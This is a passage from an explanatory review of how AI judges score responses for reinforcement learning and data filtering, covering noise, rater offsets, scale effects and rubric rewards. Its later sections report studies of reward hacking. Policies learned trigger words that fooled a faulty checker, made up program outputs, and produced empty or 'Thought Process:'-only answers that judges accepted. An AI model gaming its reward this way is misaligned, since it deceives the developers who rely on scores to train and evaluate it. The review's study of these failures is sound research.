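$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sigma_t/\sigma_e}{\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$, and $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors. Take a judge whose errors have a variance of 0.5 and groups of eight responses. If true quality within the group has a variance of 2, the push is in the right direction 98% of the time. If the responses are all fairly similar, with a variance of 0.25, the figure is 78%. A judge's reliability on a varied test set can therefore be a poor guide to its usefulness in training, where it has to separate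 several attempts by the same model at the same prompt.

Running the judge twice on the same text may not reveal these errors. Zheng and colleagues had AI judges score travel plans from 1 to 10. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, always gave identical text the same score. But when the researchers reworded a plan without changing its content, the scores varied with a standard deviation of up to about 1.3 points. Responses in a GRPO group always differ in wording, so this kind of error affects the advantages.

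### When all the responses are equally good

Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a drawback. Suppose four responses are equally good, but one gets a lucky extra point. In another group, one response is excellent and the other three are terrible:

| | Scores | Advantages | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good responses, one lucky score | 4, 4, 4, 5 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.75 |
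| One excellent response, three terrible ones | 1, 1, 1, 7 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −1.5, −1.5, −1.5, +4.5 |

GRPO reinforces the lucky response in the first group as strongly as the excellent one in the second, though there was nothing to learn from the first group. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that the squared advantages add up to the same total in every group whose scores differ, however slightly. Across many prompts, the updates from lucky responses point in different directions and tend to cancel, but they make training less steady. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that this unsteadiness is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards within a group.

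Leaving out the division helps when scores are noisy and close together. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this with a reward model trained on comparisons. Without the division, the trained chatbot's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 57.0% to 61.2%, and its creative-writing score on Arena-Hard from 61.1% to 68.1%. Leaving it out made little difference on mathematics questions with exact right-or-wrong rewards, as expected if the variation in rewards comes from real differences between responses.

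But without the division, the judge's spread no longer cancels out, so prompts on which the judge uses more of the scale have more influence. One compromise is to divide every group by the same standard deviation, calculated over the whole batch of prompts. This removes the judge's overall spread and still gives little weight to groups with nearly equal scores.

### When a 4 has to mean the same everywhere

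Many developers use a score threshold to choose examples for fine-tuning. An early case was AlpaGasus, a chatbot described in *Mastering the Craft of Data Synthesis for CodeLLMs* (2024). Its developers had ChatGPT score training examples from 0 to 5 and kept those above a threshold. For this to work, a score has to mean the same thing for every example, whoever gave it.

Suppose a developer keeps answers that score at least 4 out of 5. A large panel's scores for the answers would follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. One rater adds half a point to everything and another subtracts half a point. Leaving aside rounding and other errors, they keep these shares:

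| Who scores the answers | Share kept | Kept answers that deserve at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 16% | 100% |
| Lenient rater | 31% | 51% |
| Severe rater | 7% | 100% |

The severe rater also discards 58% of the answers that should be kept. If each rater reads half the answers, 82% of the training data consists of answers the lenient rater accepted, and two in five of the training answers are below the intended standard. An offset of half a point largely determines which answers this model learns from, although the same offset has no effect on GRPO when one judge scores the whole group.

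AI raters differ in the same way. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (2024) had three models rate the same pool of 300,000 examples from 0 to 5. GPT-4o-mini spread its scores over the middle of the scale, while a Llama model and a Mistral model mostly gave 3s. A filter that keeps only examples with the top score can still let most of them through. *DKL* (2026) had a Llama model rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and kept only those with a 10. In one dataset, 1,554 of 2,269 pairs passed. The filter was still useful, because it removed about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as badly formed.

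Developers can instead keep the top sixth of the answers each rater scored, but this is fair only if the raters received equally good answers. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) estimates how often an example that deserves one score is given each of the other scores, and corrects the scores before dividing the data.

Scales also matter when developers add rewards together. Suppose a judge's scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.5 for accuracy and 2 for style. Response A is one standard deviation above average in accuracy and half a standard deviation below average in style, so its total is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 relative to the group average. Response B is the reverse, so its total is +0.5. B gets the higher reward, although A leads by two standard deviations in accuracy and B leads by only one in style. GRPO's normalisation doesn't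 correct this, because it applies to the total. Normalising each score before adding them fixes the imbalance, but it also enlarges the noise in any quality on which the responses hardly differ.

A rule such as "stop training when the average score reaches 4.5" depends on the judge's offset too. A worse problem is that the average score can keep rising while the responses get worse. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs, and had a smaller Qwen model judge whether each program would pass its tests. When they ran the tests on new problems, the average result peaked at 0.70 at the check after step 39 and ended at 0.65, while the judge's scores kept rising. Training with the real tests reached 0.90. This was a single run, but developers can easily avoid the mistake by checking progress against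 something other than the score they are training on.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

Most experiments on noisy rewards use right-or-wrong verdicts, because researchers can reverse a known share of them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe the strength of the remaining signal as

$$J = 1 - \text{share of bad responses accepted} - \text{share of good responses rejected}$$

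If a judge accepts 20% of bad responses and rejects 30% of good ones, good responses earn an average reward of 0.7 and bad ones 0.2. The gap between them, *J*, is 0.5, half what a perfect judge would give. In one paper's mathematical model of GRPO, the policy learns if *J* is above zero, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is below zero. As long as *J* is above zero, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. The paper's experiments with a small model that wrote Python programs confirmed that the direction of learning changes when *J* crosses zero.

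Real training doesn't last for ever, and developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. El Mansouri and colleagues showed that with such a penalty, random errors also lower the final accuracy, because a weaker signal balances the penalty sooner. They trained five models on mathematics problems with a version of GRPO that leaves out the division:

| Model | No errors | 10% of bad accepted, 20% of good rejected | 30% of bad accepted, 40% of good rejected |
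|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

The same errors barely lowered one model's accuracy but halved another's, though the first two models worked on easier problems. Some of the damage may come from the set-up. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that these runs lacked clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update, and that restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

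El Mansouri and colleagues' noise correction raised Qwen3-4B from 39.5% to 45.2% at the lower error rate. But once the group mean is subtracted, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/*J*, so it may work mainly by strengthening the reward relative to the penalty. A developer could do that without knowing the error rates.

It also matters whether errors affect single responses or a whole group. Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of the test results in different ways and measured the final performance with correct tests:

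| Errors during training | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results reversed in 10% of groups | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| All results reversed for 10% of single responses | 0.863 | 0.835 |

Reversing the scores of a whole group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average push is still in the right direction, at 0.9 − 0.1, or 80%, of its normal strength. Reversing the scores of single responses scrambles the order within a group. Some settings had only one run, so the exact differences are uncertain. Real errors probably fall between these two cases. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that a checker's errors on responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53 for one model and 0.66 for another, though prompts that are hard to check may explain part of this.

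Errors that repeat do more harm than errors that vary each time. If the answer key is wrong, training rewards the policy for the same wrong answer whenever the question comes up. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that earlier claims that models can learn from entirely wrong answer keys were mistaken, because some of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Models trained on keys that really were wrong did 8–10% worse on mathematics than models trained on correct ones. Ordinary human annotation errors lowered performance on writing database queries by 5–12%.

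A loss of 8–10% from wholly wrong answers is surprisingly small, and suggests that some of the gains in these experiments don't come from the rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards improved a Qwen mathematics model by 21.4 points on a standard test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the test may have been in the Qwen model's training data. Given the first 60% of a test problem, the model could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, while a Llama model could do so in 3.8%. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the literature may overstate how much noise other models can tolerate.

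### Errors that a policy can exploit

Random errors push the policy in different directions and partly cancel out, while a consistent bias accumulates. Suppose that in each group, noise pushes the policy by 1 in a random direction, and a slight preference for long answers pushes it by 0.1 towards length. After 100 groups, the random pushes typically add up to about 10, and so does the bias. After 10,000 groups, the random pushes add up to about 100 and the bias to 1,000.

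The parts of a score therefore affect training differently. A single judge's offset and spread cancel in GRPO, and occasion noise mostly slows learning. But the policy can learn a judge's stable views about particular items, which a panel would partly average out. If Ana were the only judge, the policy might learn from her dislike of medical mistakes to avoid medical details altogether.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into a checker for arithmetic problems. In one version, the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, models improved from about 20% accuracy to 85.6% with correct checking. Accuracy stopped rising at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

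Models that learned to begin with "Certainly!" still did the arithmetic, but once nearly every response received the full reward, the reward no longer pushed them to improve. Models that learned to include "python" wrote a program and then made up its output, since they had no way to run it. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the original model used a phrase and whether responses containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Phrases that went with worse responses led to collapse if they were common, but died out before the policy could exploit them if they were rare.

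The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In another version, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, and accuracy levelled off below its normal peak. When it accepted only those that were too high, or only those that were too low, it made fewer mistakes at first but the models ended up worse, probably because the reward now favoured consistently overestimating or underestimating.

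Wrongly rejecting good responses did much less damage. When the checker rejected every answer in English, almost no correct answer earned a reward at first. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

AI judges have similar weaknesses that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a judge that tended to accept responses with a promising opening. Eventually, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. A person reading the outputs would spot either problem at once, but the average reward would be very high.

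Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct checker at every tenth step mostly restored normal progress in the milder cases. To prevent the "python" collapse, they had to use it at every second step. Even then, in most cases the models kept the habit that fooled the faulty checker and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

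## Do AI judges give steadier numbers than people?

A developer who uses one AI judge for all the scoring no longer has to reconcile Ana's severity with Ben's leniency. But the judge has its own tendency to score too high or too low, its scores depend on the wording of the prompt, and it may score the same answer differently the next time.

### How an AI judge produces a score

An AI judge receives a prompt with the question, the answer to be scored and the scale, and sometimes a rubric or a correct answer. Like any language model, it writes its reply in short pieces of text called tokens, and before each one it calculates a probability for every possible token. When it reaches the score, it might assign a probability of 55% to a 4 and 45% to a 5.

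A setting called temperature controls how the software uses these probabilities to pick a token. At a temperature of 1, it picks at random according to the probabilities, so the same answer gets a 4 on some runs and a 5 on others. At 0, it picks the most likely token, here the 4.

Setting the temperature to 0 turns off the randomness, which makes scores more repeatable but discards information. Suppose the judge has a 55% chance of giving one answer a 4 and a 45% chance of giving it a 5, while for a second answer the chances are 55% for a 4 and 45% for a 3. At a temperature of 0, both answers get a 4. If the developer averages over the probabilities instead, the first gets 4.45 and the second 3.55. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes an early method of this kind, in which researchers ran GPT-4 20 times at a temperature of 1 and combined the scores. For the first answer,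 an average of 20 runs would typically be about 0.11 away from 4.45.

Many AI judges write out their reasoning before giving a score. The probabilities they then assign to the possible scores reflect only the uncertainty left after that particular reasoning, so several complete runs show more of the overall uncertainty than one set of probabilities does. Neither method corrects a judge that is always too harsh.

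### What one judge removes and what it keeps

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score the same 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each model scored every essay three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The variance in the scores divides into much the same parts as human raters' scores do:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and topics | 60% |
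| Judges' offsets | 17% |
| Judges' views of particular essays and topics | 15% |
| Differences between runs | 8% |

With a single judge, the offset doesn't affect the order of the essays, but the judge's particular views and the differences between runs still do. By these figures, two runs of the same judge would correlate at about 0.91, and single runs of two different judges at about 0.72. Averaging many runs removes only the differences between runs, the last 8%.

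The offsets were large. On average, Llama 3.3 scored essays 30 points above the human scores, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. Yet the correlation with human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges, so a developer who looked only at correlations would not have noticed the difference in severity.

On four sets of English essays, the average scores of the most lenient and most severe AI judges were 15–33% of the scale apart, while those of two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Sunkavalli estimates that leniency varied 8 to 15 times as much among the AI judges as among trained raters. Two raters are too few for a precise estimate, and the comparison favours the people because they had trained for the task and the AI judges had only a prompt. Still, the results show that giving several models the same instructions doesn't make them apply the same standards.

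An offset matters most when a score has to clear a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Brazilian essays passed on their human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. After Sunkavalli corrected the offset using 100 essays with human scores, that fell to 10%, while 16% failed on their human scores but passed on the judge's. The remaining errors come mainly from disagreements about particular essays, where the human scores may be wrong too.

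A judge's severity can also change when its developer releases a new version. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the scores. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, and moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time.

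Rewording the instructions can change which judges are severe. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the English rubric, the order of the judges from lenient to severe had a rank correlation of only 0.56 with the original order. The order changed much less for the Portuguese rubric, with a correlation of 0.89.

### Agreement among judges and among people

Li and colleagues compared their 12 human raters with six AI models on the same kinds of text. They report the reliability of each group's average score. Because one group was twice as large as the other, a fair comparison needs the reliability of a single rater, which the Spearman–Brown formula gives when worked backwards. For the scale from 0 to 5:

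| What the raters judged | One person | One AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Toxicity | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Moral choices | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Truthfulness of answers | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Quality of chatbot answers | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The AI judges agreed with one another more than people did on narrow questions, but much less on the overall quality of a text. People scored only 25 texts of each kind, so these figures are rough. The six models ranged from GPT-4o to a small Mistral model, so a developer who used only strong judges might see more agreement.

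A detailed rubric doesn't necessarily make AI judges agree with an expert as often as another person does. For *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), experts marked 224 handwritten answers from high-school mathematics exams. A second person marked 50 of them with the same rubric and gave exactly the same mark 82% of the time. The best of four AI judges matched the expert's mark on 38% of the full set.

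In 26 of the 64 cases where Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points out, the disagreement was over how many points to deduct for a mistake. Gemini often gave partial credit where the human marker followed the rubric strictly. It matched the experts' marks on 68% of solutions written by AI models. A developer who tests a judge only on AI-written text may therefore overestimate how well it will mark people's work.

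### Asking the same judge again

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three AI judges three times each, with identical prompts and settings. In one task, the judges labeled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with the original article. Accuracy here is the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Judge | Agreement between runs (alpha) | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no random sampling |
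|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

These were yes/no labels, so using categories does not alone make an AI judge consistent. Majority votes raised accuracy by one to three points. Without random sampling, the judges gave the same labels on every run, but they were no more accurate than in a single run with sampling.

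The same judges also scored summaries from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were fairly consistent on coherence and factual accuracy, but all three judges were inconsistent on fluency. The fluency result may be partly due to the coefficient, since alpha falls when the scores hardly vary.

AI judges tend to be steadier on concrete questions. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), they assessed the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Alpha between runs was above 0.90 when the judges rated whether an agent worked efficiently and chose suitable tools, but lower when they rated the quality of its plan and its logical consistency.

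Small differences between runs can change which answer comes first. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), one judge scored eight attempts at reading each of 39 tables, and scored every attempt three times. It gave 68.6% of attempts the same score all three times, but the set of top-scoring attempts stayed the same for only 41% of tables. The attempts were probably so similar that a change of a point or two was enough to reorder them.

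The same is true of average scores. In *MÖVE* (2026), a set of German public-sector tasks, GPT-4o mini scored 200 examples per task ten times. The uncertainty in the averages was small enough to distinguish strong models from weak ones, but about as large as the gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

Any two runs of the table judge gave the same score 76–81% of the time. In the trials described earlier, people repeated 74% of their labels and 63% of their ratings, but the tasks were too different for these figures to show that AI judges are steadier.

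### The same answers on 13 scales

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) varied only the range of the scale. GPT-5-mini answered questions from six public test sets, then scored its own 2,284 answers on 13 scales. The researchers asked it for a single number between the minimum and the maximum, without describing what any score meant. They then converted all the scores to a 0-to-100 range and compared them with those from the 0-to-5 scale.

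On average, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. The average includes ranges that developers would rarely choose, such as 0.74 to 1.48, on which 24.0% of scores moved by more than 10 points. On the scales from 0 to 10, 0 to 50 and 0 to 100, about 10% of scores moved that much. All these figures include any scores that would have changed even if the judge had used the 0-to-5 scale again.

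Kim and colleagues then added two test sets and divided all eight into tasks that need judgement and tasks with checkable answers. On average, 19.9% of scores changed in the first group and 11.8% in the second. But the ranges for the two groups overlap. On Arena-Hard, a collection of open-ended requests, 9.9% of scores changed, compared with 14.6% on competition mathematics. The largest share, 26.0%, was on a test of following explicit instructions, which Kim and colleagues had placed in the judgement group.

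Some unusual ranges led to much larger changes, because the judge favoured certain numbers:

| Scale | Most common score | Share of scores | Value out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 79% | 100 |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 78% | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 33% | 90 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58% | 80 |

On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge often wrote 7.0 for answers that would have received the maximum on another scale. Converted to a 0-to-100 scale, 7.0 becomes 80, because it is 80% of the way from 6.2 to 7.2. After conversion, 81.5% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those given directly on the 0-to-100 scale. For the scale from 6.0 to 7.0, only 16.0% did. Both scales are one point wide, so the larger differences came from the position of the maximum.

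Kim and colleagues anchored the scale by telling the judge to give a perfect answer 7.2 and a completely incorrect one 6.2. This reduced the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale. The share fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on one set of mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard, perhaps because it is harder to say when an open-ended answer is perfect.

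The choice of judge mattered even more. When the scale changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 5.3% of the scores from Qwen3.7-Plus moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of those from the small Llama-3.1-8B. But GPT-5-mini ranked eight models in the same order on all six scales checked, for both mathematics problems and open-ended requests.

### A more reassuring result

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared AI judges' scores with people's. Ten people rated the sentiment of each of 501 sentences, and 15 people rated the toxicity of each of 521 others. The researchers combined ten models, four scales and three levels of prompt detail to make 120 judge designs for each task. On a scale from 1 to 7, a judge's average score was typically 0.11 points from the human average.

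Individual scores were less accurate than averages, because averaging lets scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low. The typical error for one sentence was 0.37 points for sentiment. For toxicity, it was more than 0.5 points in 83% of the designs.

Finer scales produced slightly less bias, averaging 0.08 points on the scales from 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, compared with 0.15 on those from 1 to 7 and −3 to 3. Much of this gap comes from the −3 to 3 scale. A harmless sentence should get −3 for toxicity, but 0 looks like the natural score for something neutral, so judges rated toxicity too high. Changing the scale altered a judge's average toxicity score by 0.19 points on average, and by up to 0.93. Without the −3 to 3 scale, the average change was 0.07 points. Longer prompts that explained the scale also reduced the problem.

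In a separate task, the judges saw a question, the correct answer and a model's answer, and said whether the model was right. Across 60 designs, accuracy on 600 answers averaged 96.5%, but the kinds of mistakes varied by design. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, and differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between models.

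These changes look larger than they are, because leniency is a percentage of the judge's errors, which are few. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors in 600 answers. A leniency of 81.3% means that about 17 of those errors are wrong answers it accepted, and 52.4% means about 11. So the longer prompt changed the number of wrong answers accepted by about six, or 1% of all the answers. A difference of 56 points would involve about 12 answers.

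Accuracy may also look too high. For 553 of the 600 answers, at least 90% of the designs agreed, and the researchers took the majority verdict as correct, so any mistake that nearly all the judges shared counted as a right answer. People resolved the other 47 answers, and on those, changing only the model reversed the verdict 36.5% of the time on average. Like human raters, AI judges label clear cases consistently but are much less consistent near the boundary.

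### Why the results seem to conflict

Kim and colleagues counted individual scores that moved, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff mostly reported averages. If one score rises by 15 points and another falls by 15, Kim and colleagues' method counts two large changes, but the average stays the same and shows no bias. The averages in Kim and colleagues' data were fairly stable too. Switching between the 0–5 and 0–100 scales changed the average score on each of the six original test sets by at most 4.1 points out of 100, although about one score in ten moved by more than 10.

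The tasks also differed. Li and colleagues converted a judge's scores on different scales to the same range and measured how closely they matched. The average ICC was 0.95 for toxicity, one of the qualities that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested, but 0.74 for chatbot answers. The choice of scale therefore seems to matter less when judging the tone of a single sentence than when judging the quality of a long answer.

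The third difference is the reference point. A score can move a long way from the judge's own 0-to-5 score and end up closer to a human's, and Kim and colleagues' measure would still count it as a disagreement. Li and colleagues asked which scale brought the AI judges' average closest to people's:

| Scale | ICC, people and AI judges | ICC, average of 12 people | ICC, average of six AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
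| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

The 0-to-5 scale did best overall, but its lead over 0 to 100 is tiny for a sample of 150 texts. The best scale also varied with the task. Agreement was highest on 0 to 10 for chatbot answers and on 0 to 100 for the similarity of sentences. Overall, 0 to 10 did worst even though 0 to 100 is finer, which suggests that a finer range isn't harmful in itself. Part of the poor result for 0 to 10 may come from the people, who agreed with each other least on that scale, while the AI judges agreed slightly more on it than on the others. This is weak evidence for preferring 0 to 5, and none of these studies found a scale that was best for every task.

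### When a middle verdict disappears

Changing the number of categories can seem to change which judge is best. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI judges on plans in which an AI agent chose software tools for a task. The judges gave each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four criteria, and the researchers compared these verdicts with scores that a program had calculated from a correct plan. When the researchers reduced the three verdicts to two, GPT-OSS-20B rose from fifth place to first, and QwQ-32B fell from first to joint fourth. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.03.

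This reshuffle follows from how the researchers recoded the middle verdict. They changed a 0.5 to 0 if the program's score was below 0.5, and to 1 otherwise, so every 0.5 ended up on the correct side. For example, a judge that gave every plan 0.5 would go from 50% agreement to 100% on plans whose correct score was 0 or 1.

If most of the correct scores are 0 or 1, each middle verdict earns half a point before the change and a full point after it. A judge's agreement should then rise by about half its share of middle verdicts, which is close to what happened:

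| Judge | Middle verdicts | Expected rise, in points | Actual rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.2% | 14.1 | 11.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 15.2% | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.0% | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 12.2% | 6.1 | 8.3 |

Verma and colleagues recommend keeping three levels, but their test can't show whether three are better than two. A fairer test would count every 0.5 as a fail or have the judges assess the plans again with only two options.

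### One answer at a time or two together

When a single AI judge scores two answers separately, it shifts both scores up or down by the same amount, which removes one of the main reasons to prefer comparisons over separate scores.

A judge that sees two answers together can pick the better one even when both would get the same score. GPT-5-mini gave 79% of answers the maximum on the 0-to-5 scale, so two answers drawn at random would both get a 5 about 62% of the time.

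But an AI judge may not choose consistently between two options. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's study, the judges also compared two chatbots' conversations and could pick one or call a tie. Alpha between runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3, lower in each case than for the yes/no labels. The yes/no labels were for different material, so the format may not explain the lower alpha. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which leading AI judges were inconsistent in their preferences in about a quarter of difficult cases.

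AI judges can also favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, which cannot happen when they score one answer at a time. Developers can detect this bias by running each comparison in both orders, as Bansal and colleagues did with GPT-3.5-Turbo, but this doubles the number of judgements.

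## What is gained and lost when scores are replaced by yes/no criteria or comparisons?

A developer who doesn't trust scores can instead ask raters narrow yes/no questions, such as whether an answer mentions a particular risk, or ask them which of two answers is better. Narrow questions leave raters less to interpret, but someone has to choose the questions and combine the results. With comparisons, raters don't have to decide what a 4 means, but they don't record how much better one answer is.

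### Turning a checklist into a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and science questions, with a separate rubric for each question. An AI model wrote each rubric from a good reference answer, and the rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. In one version of the method, an AI judge decided whether a response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it met:

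$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria, which a response met by avoiding a common mistake, had a weight of 0.9.

A rubric for the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets might look like this:

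| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 1.0 | No | No |
| Explains whether a few days' use is usually safe | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Advises checking with a doctor or pharmacist | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Suggests taking it with food | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Makes no false claims about ibuprofen | 0.9 | No | Yes |

Answer A earns 1.0 of the 3.6 available points, a reward of 0.28. Answer B, which only advises the user to ask a doctor, earns 1.6 points, a reward of 0.44. It passes the last criterion because it makes no claims about ibuprofen.

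Ana and Ben would probably fill in this table identically, although Ana gave answer A a 5 and Ben gave it a 3. They disagreed mainly about how much its mistake mattered, and the developer has now settled that by choosing the weights.

AI judges can answer such questions very consistently. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge each criterion three times, and on average 1.27% of its verdicts differed from the majority. At that rate, two verdicts on the same criterion would match about 97% of the time. The judge that scored attempts at reading tables was less consistent, but it was a different model doing a different task.

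### Better criteria or a better format?

Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which doctors wrote the marking criteria. In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. Each time, the judge gave a response a single score from 1 to 10, but it had different information to work with:

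| What the judge had besides the question and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written criteria, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by doctors | 34.8% |
| AI-written criteria, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubric raised the result by 12 points over a score given without one. The gain came from telling the judge what to look for, not from replacing numbers with yes/no labels, since the judge gave a score from 1 to 10 in every row.

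The researchers also compared this approach with the weighted sum of yes/no verdicts. Letting the judge read the whole rubric and give one number worked best overall. The researchers describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle. Summing verdicts on four general criteria, such as conciseness and factual correctness, worked less well than using criteria written for each question.

The bare score was a weak baseline because its instructions explained only that 1 meant very poor and 10 meant excellent. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a scale with a description of every point would have done.

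HealthBench also gives models trained with rubrics an advantage, because its own scores come from yes/no criteria. A model that learns to cover every point on one checklist will do well on another, whether or not readers would find its answers better. In the main experiments, training with rubrics led to HealthBench scores up to 31% higher than training with bare scores. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was at most 7%. The multiple-choice test is a fairer check, but the two tests also cover different subjects, so their formats may not explain the whole difference. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so the models may also have learned to write answers that this particular judge rates highly.

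Rubrics seem to help weak judges most. When the researchers trained models with four different judges, rubrics improved the result by 4.7 points with the smallest judge and by 0.1 to 2.6 points with the others. They also report that rubrics made results more consistent across judges, but the difference is small. Results varied by 2.9 points with rubrics and 3.4 without.

### When the criteria are wrong

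Using a bad checklist can lead to worse judgments than using none. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, had two small models write yes/no checklists and use them to choose the better of two responses. The pairs were difficult ones in which the worse response was more polished. GPT-5 graded the checklists from 1 to 5, and the researchers picked 300 pairs that had at least one good checklist (4 or 5) and one poor one (1 or 2).

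| Checklist | Accuracy, Tulu3-8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Part of this result follows from how the checklists were graded, because GPT-5 scored them partly on how well they separated the better response from the worse one. But the table shows that the judges followed the criteria even when the criteria misled them. A checklist written by the same model that used it made little difference on average.

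The researchers then trained judges to decide whether a checklist was helpful and to ignore it if not. They also trained the models that wrote the checklists. On the benchmark RM-Bench, the Qwen3-8B judge reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 81.3% when trained without checklists. For Tulu3-8B, accuracy was only slightly higher, at 65.6% compared with 64.9%.

### How much a yes/no answer leaves out

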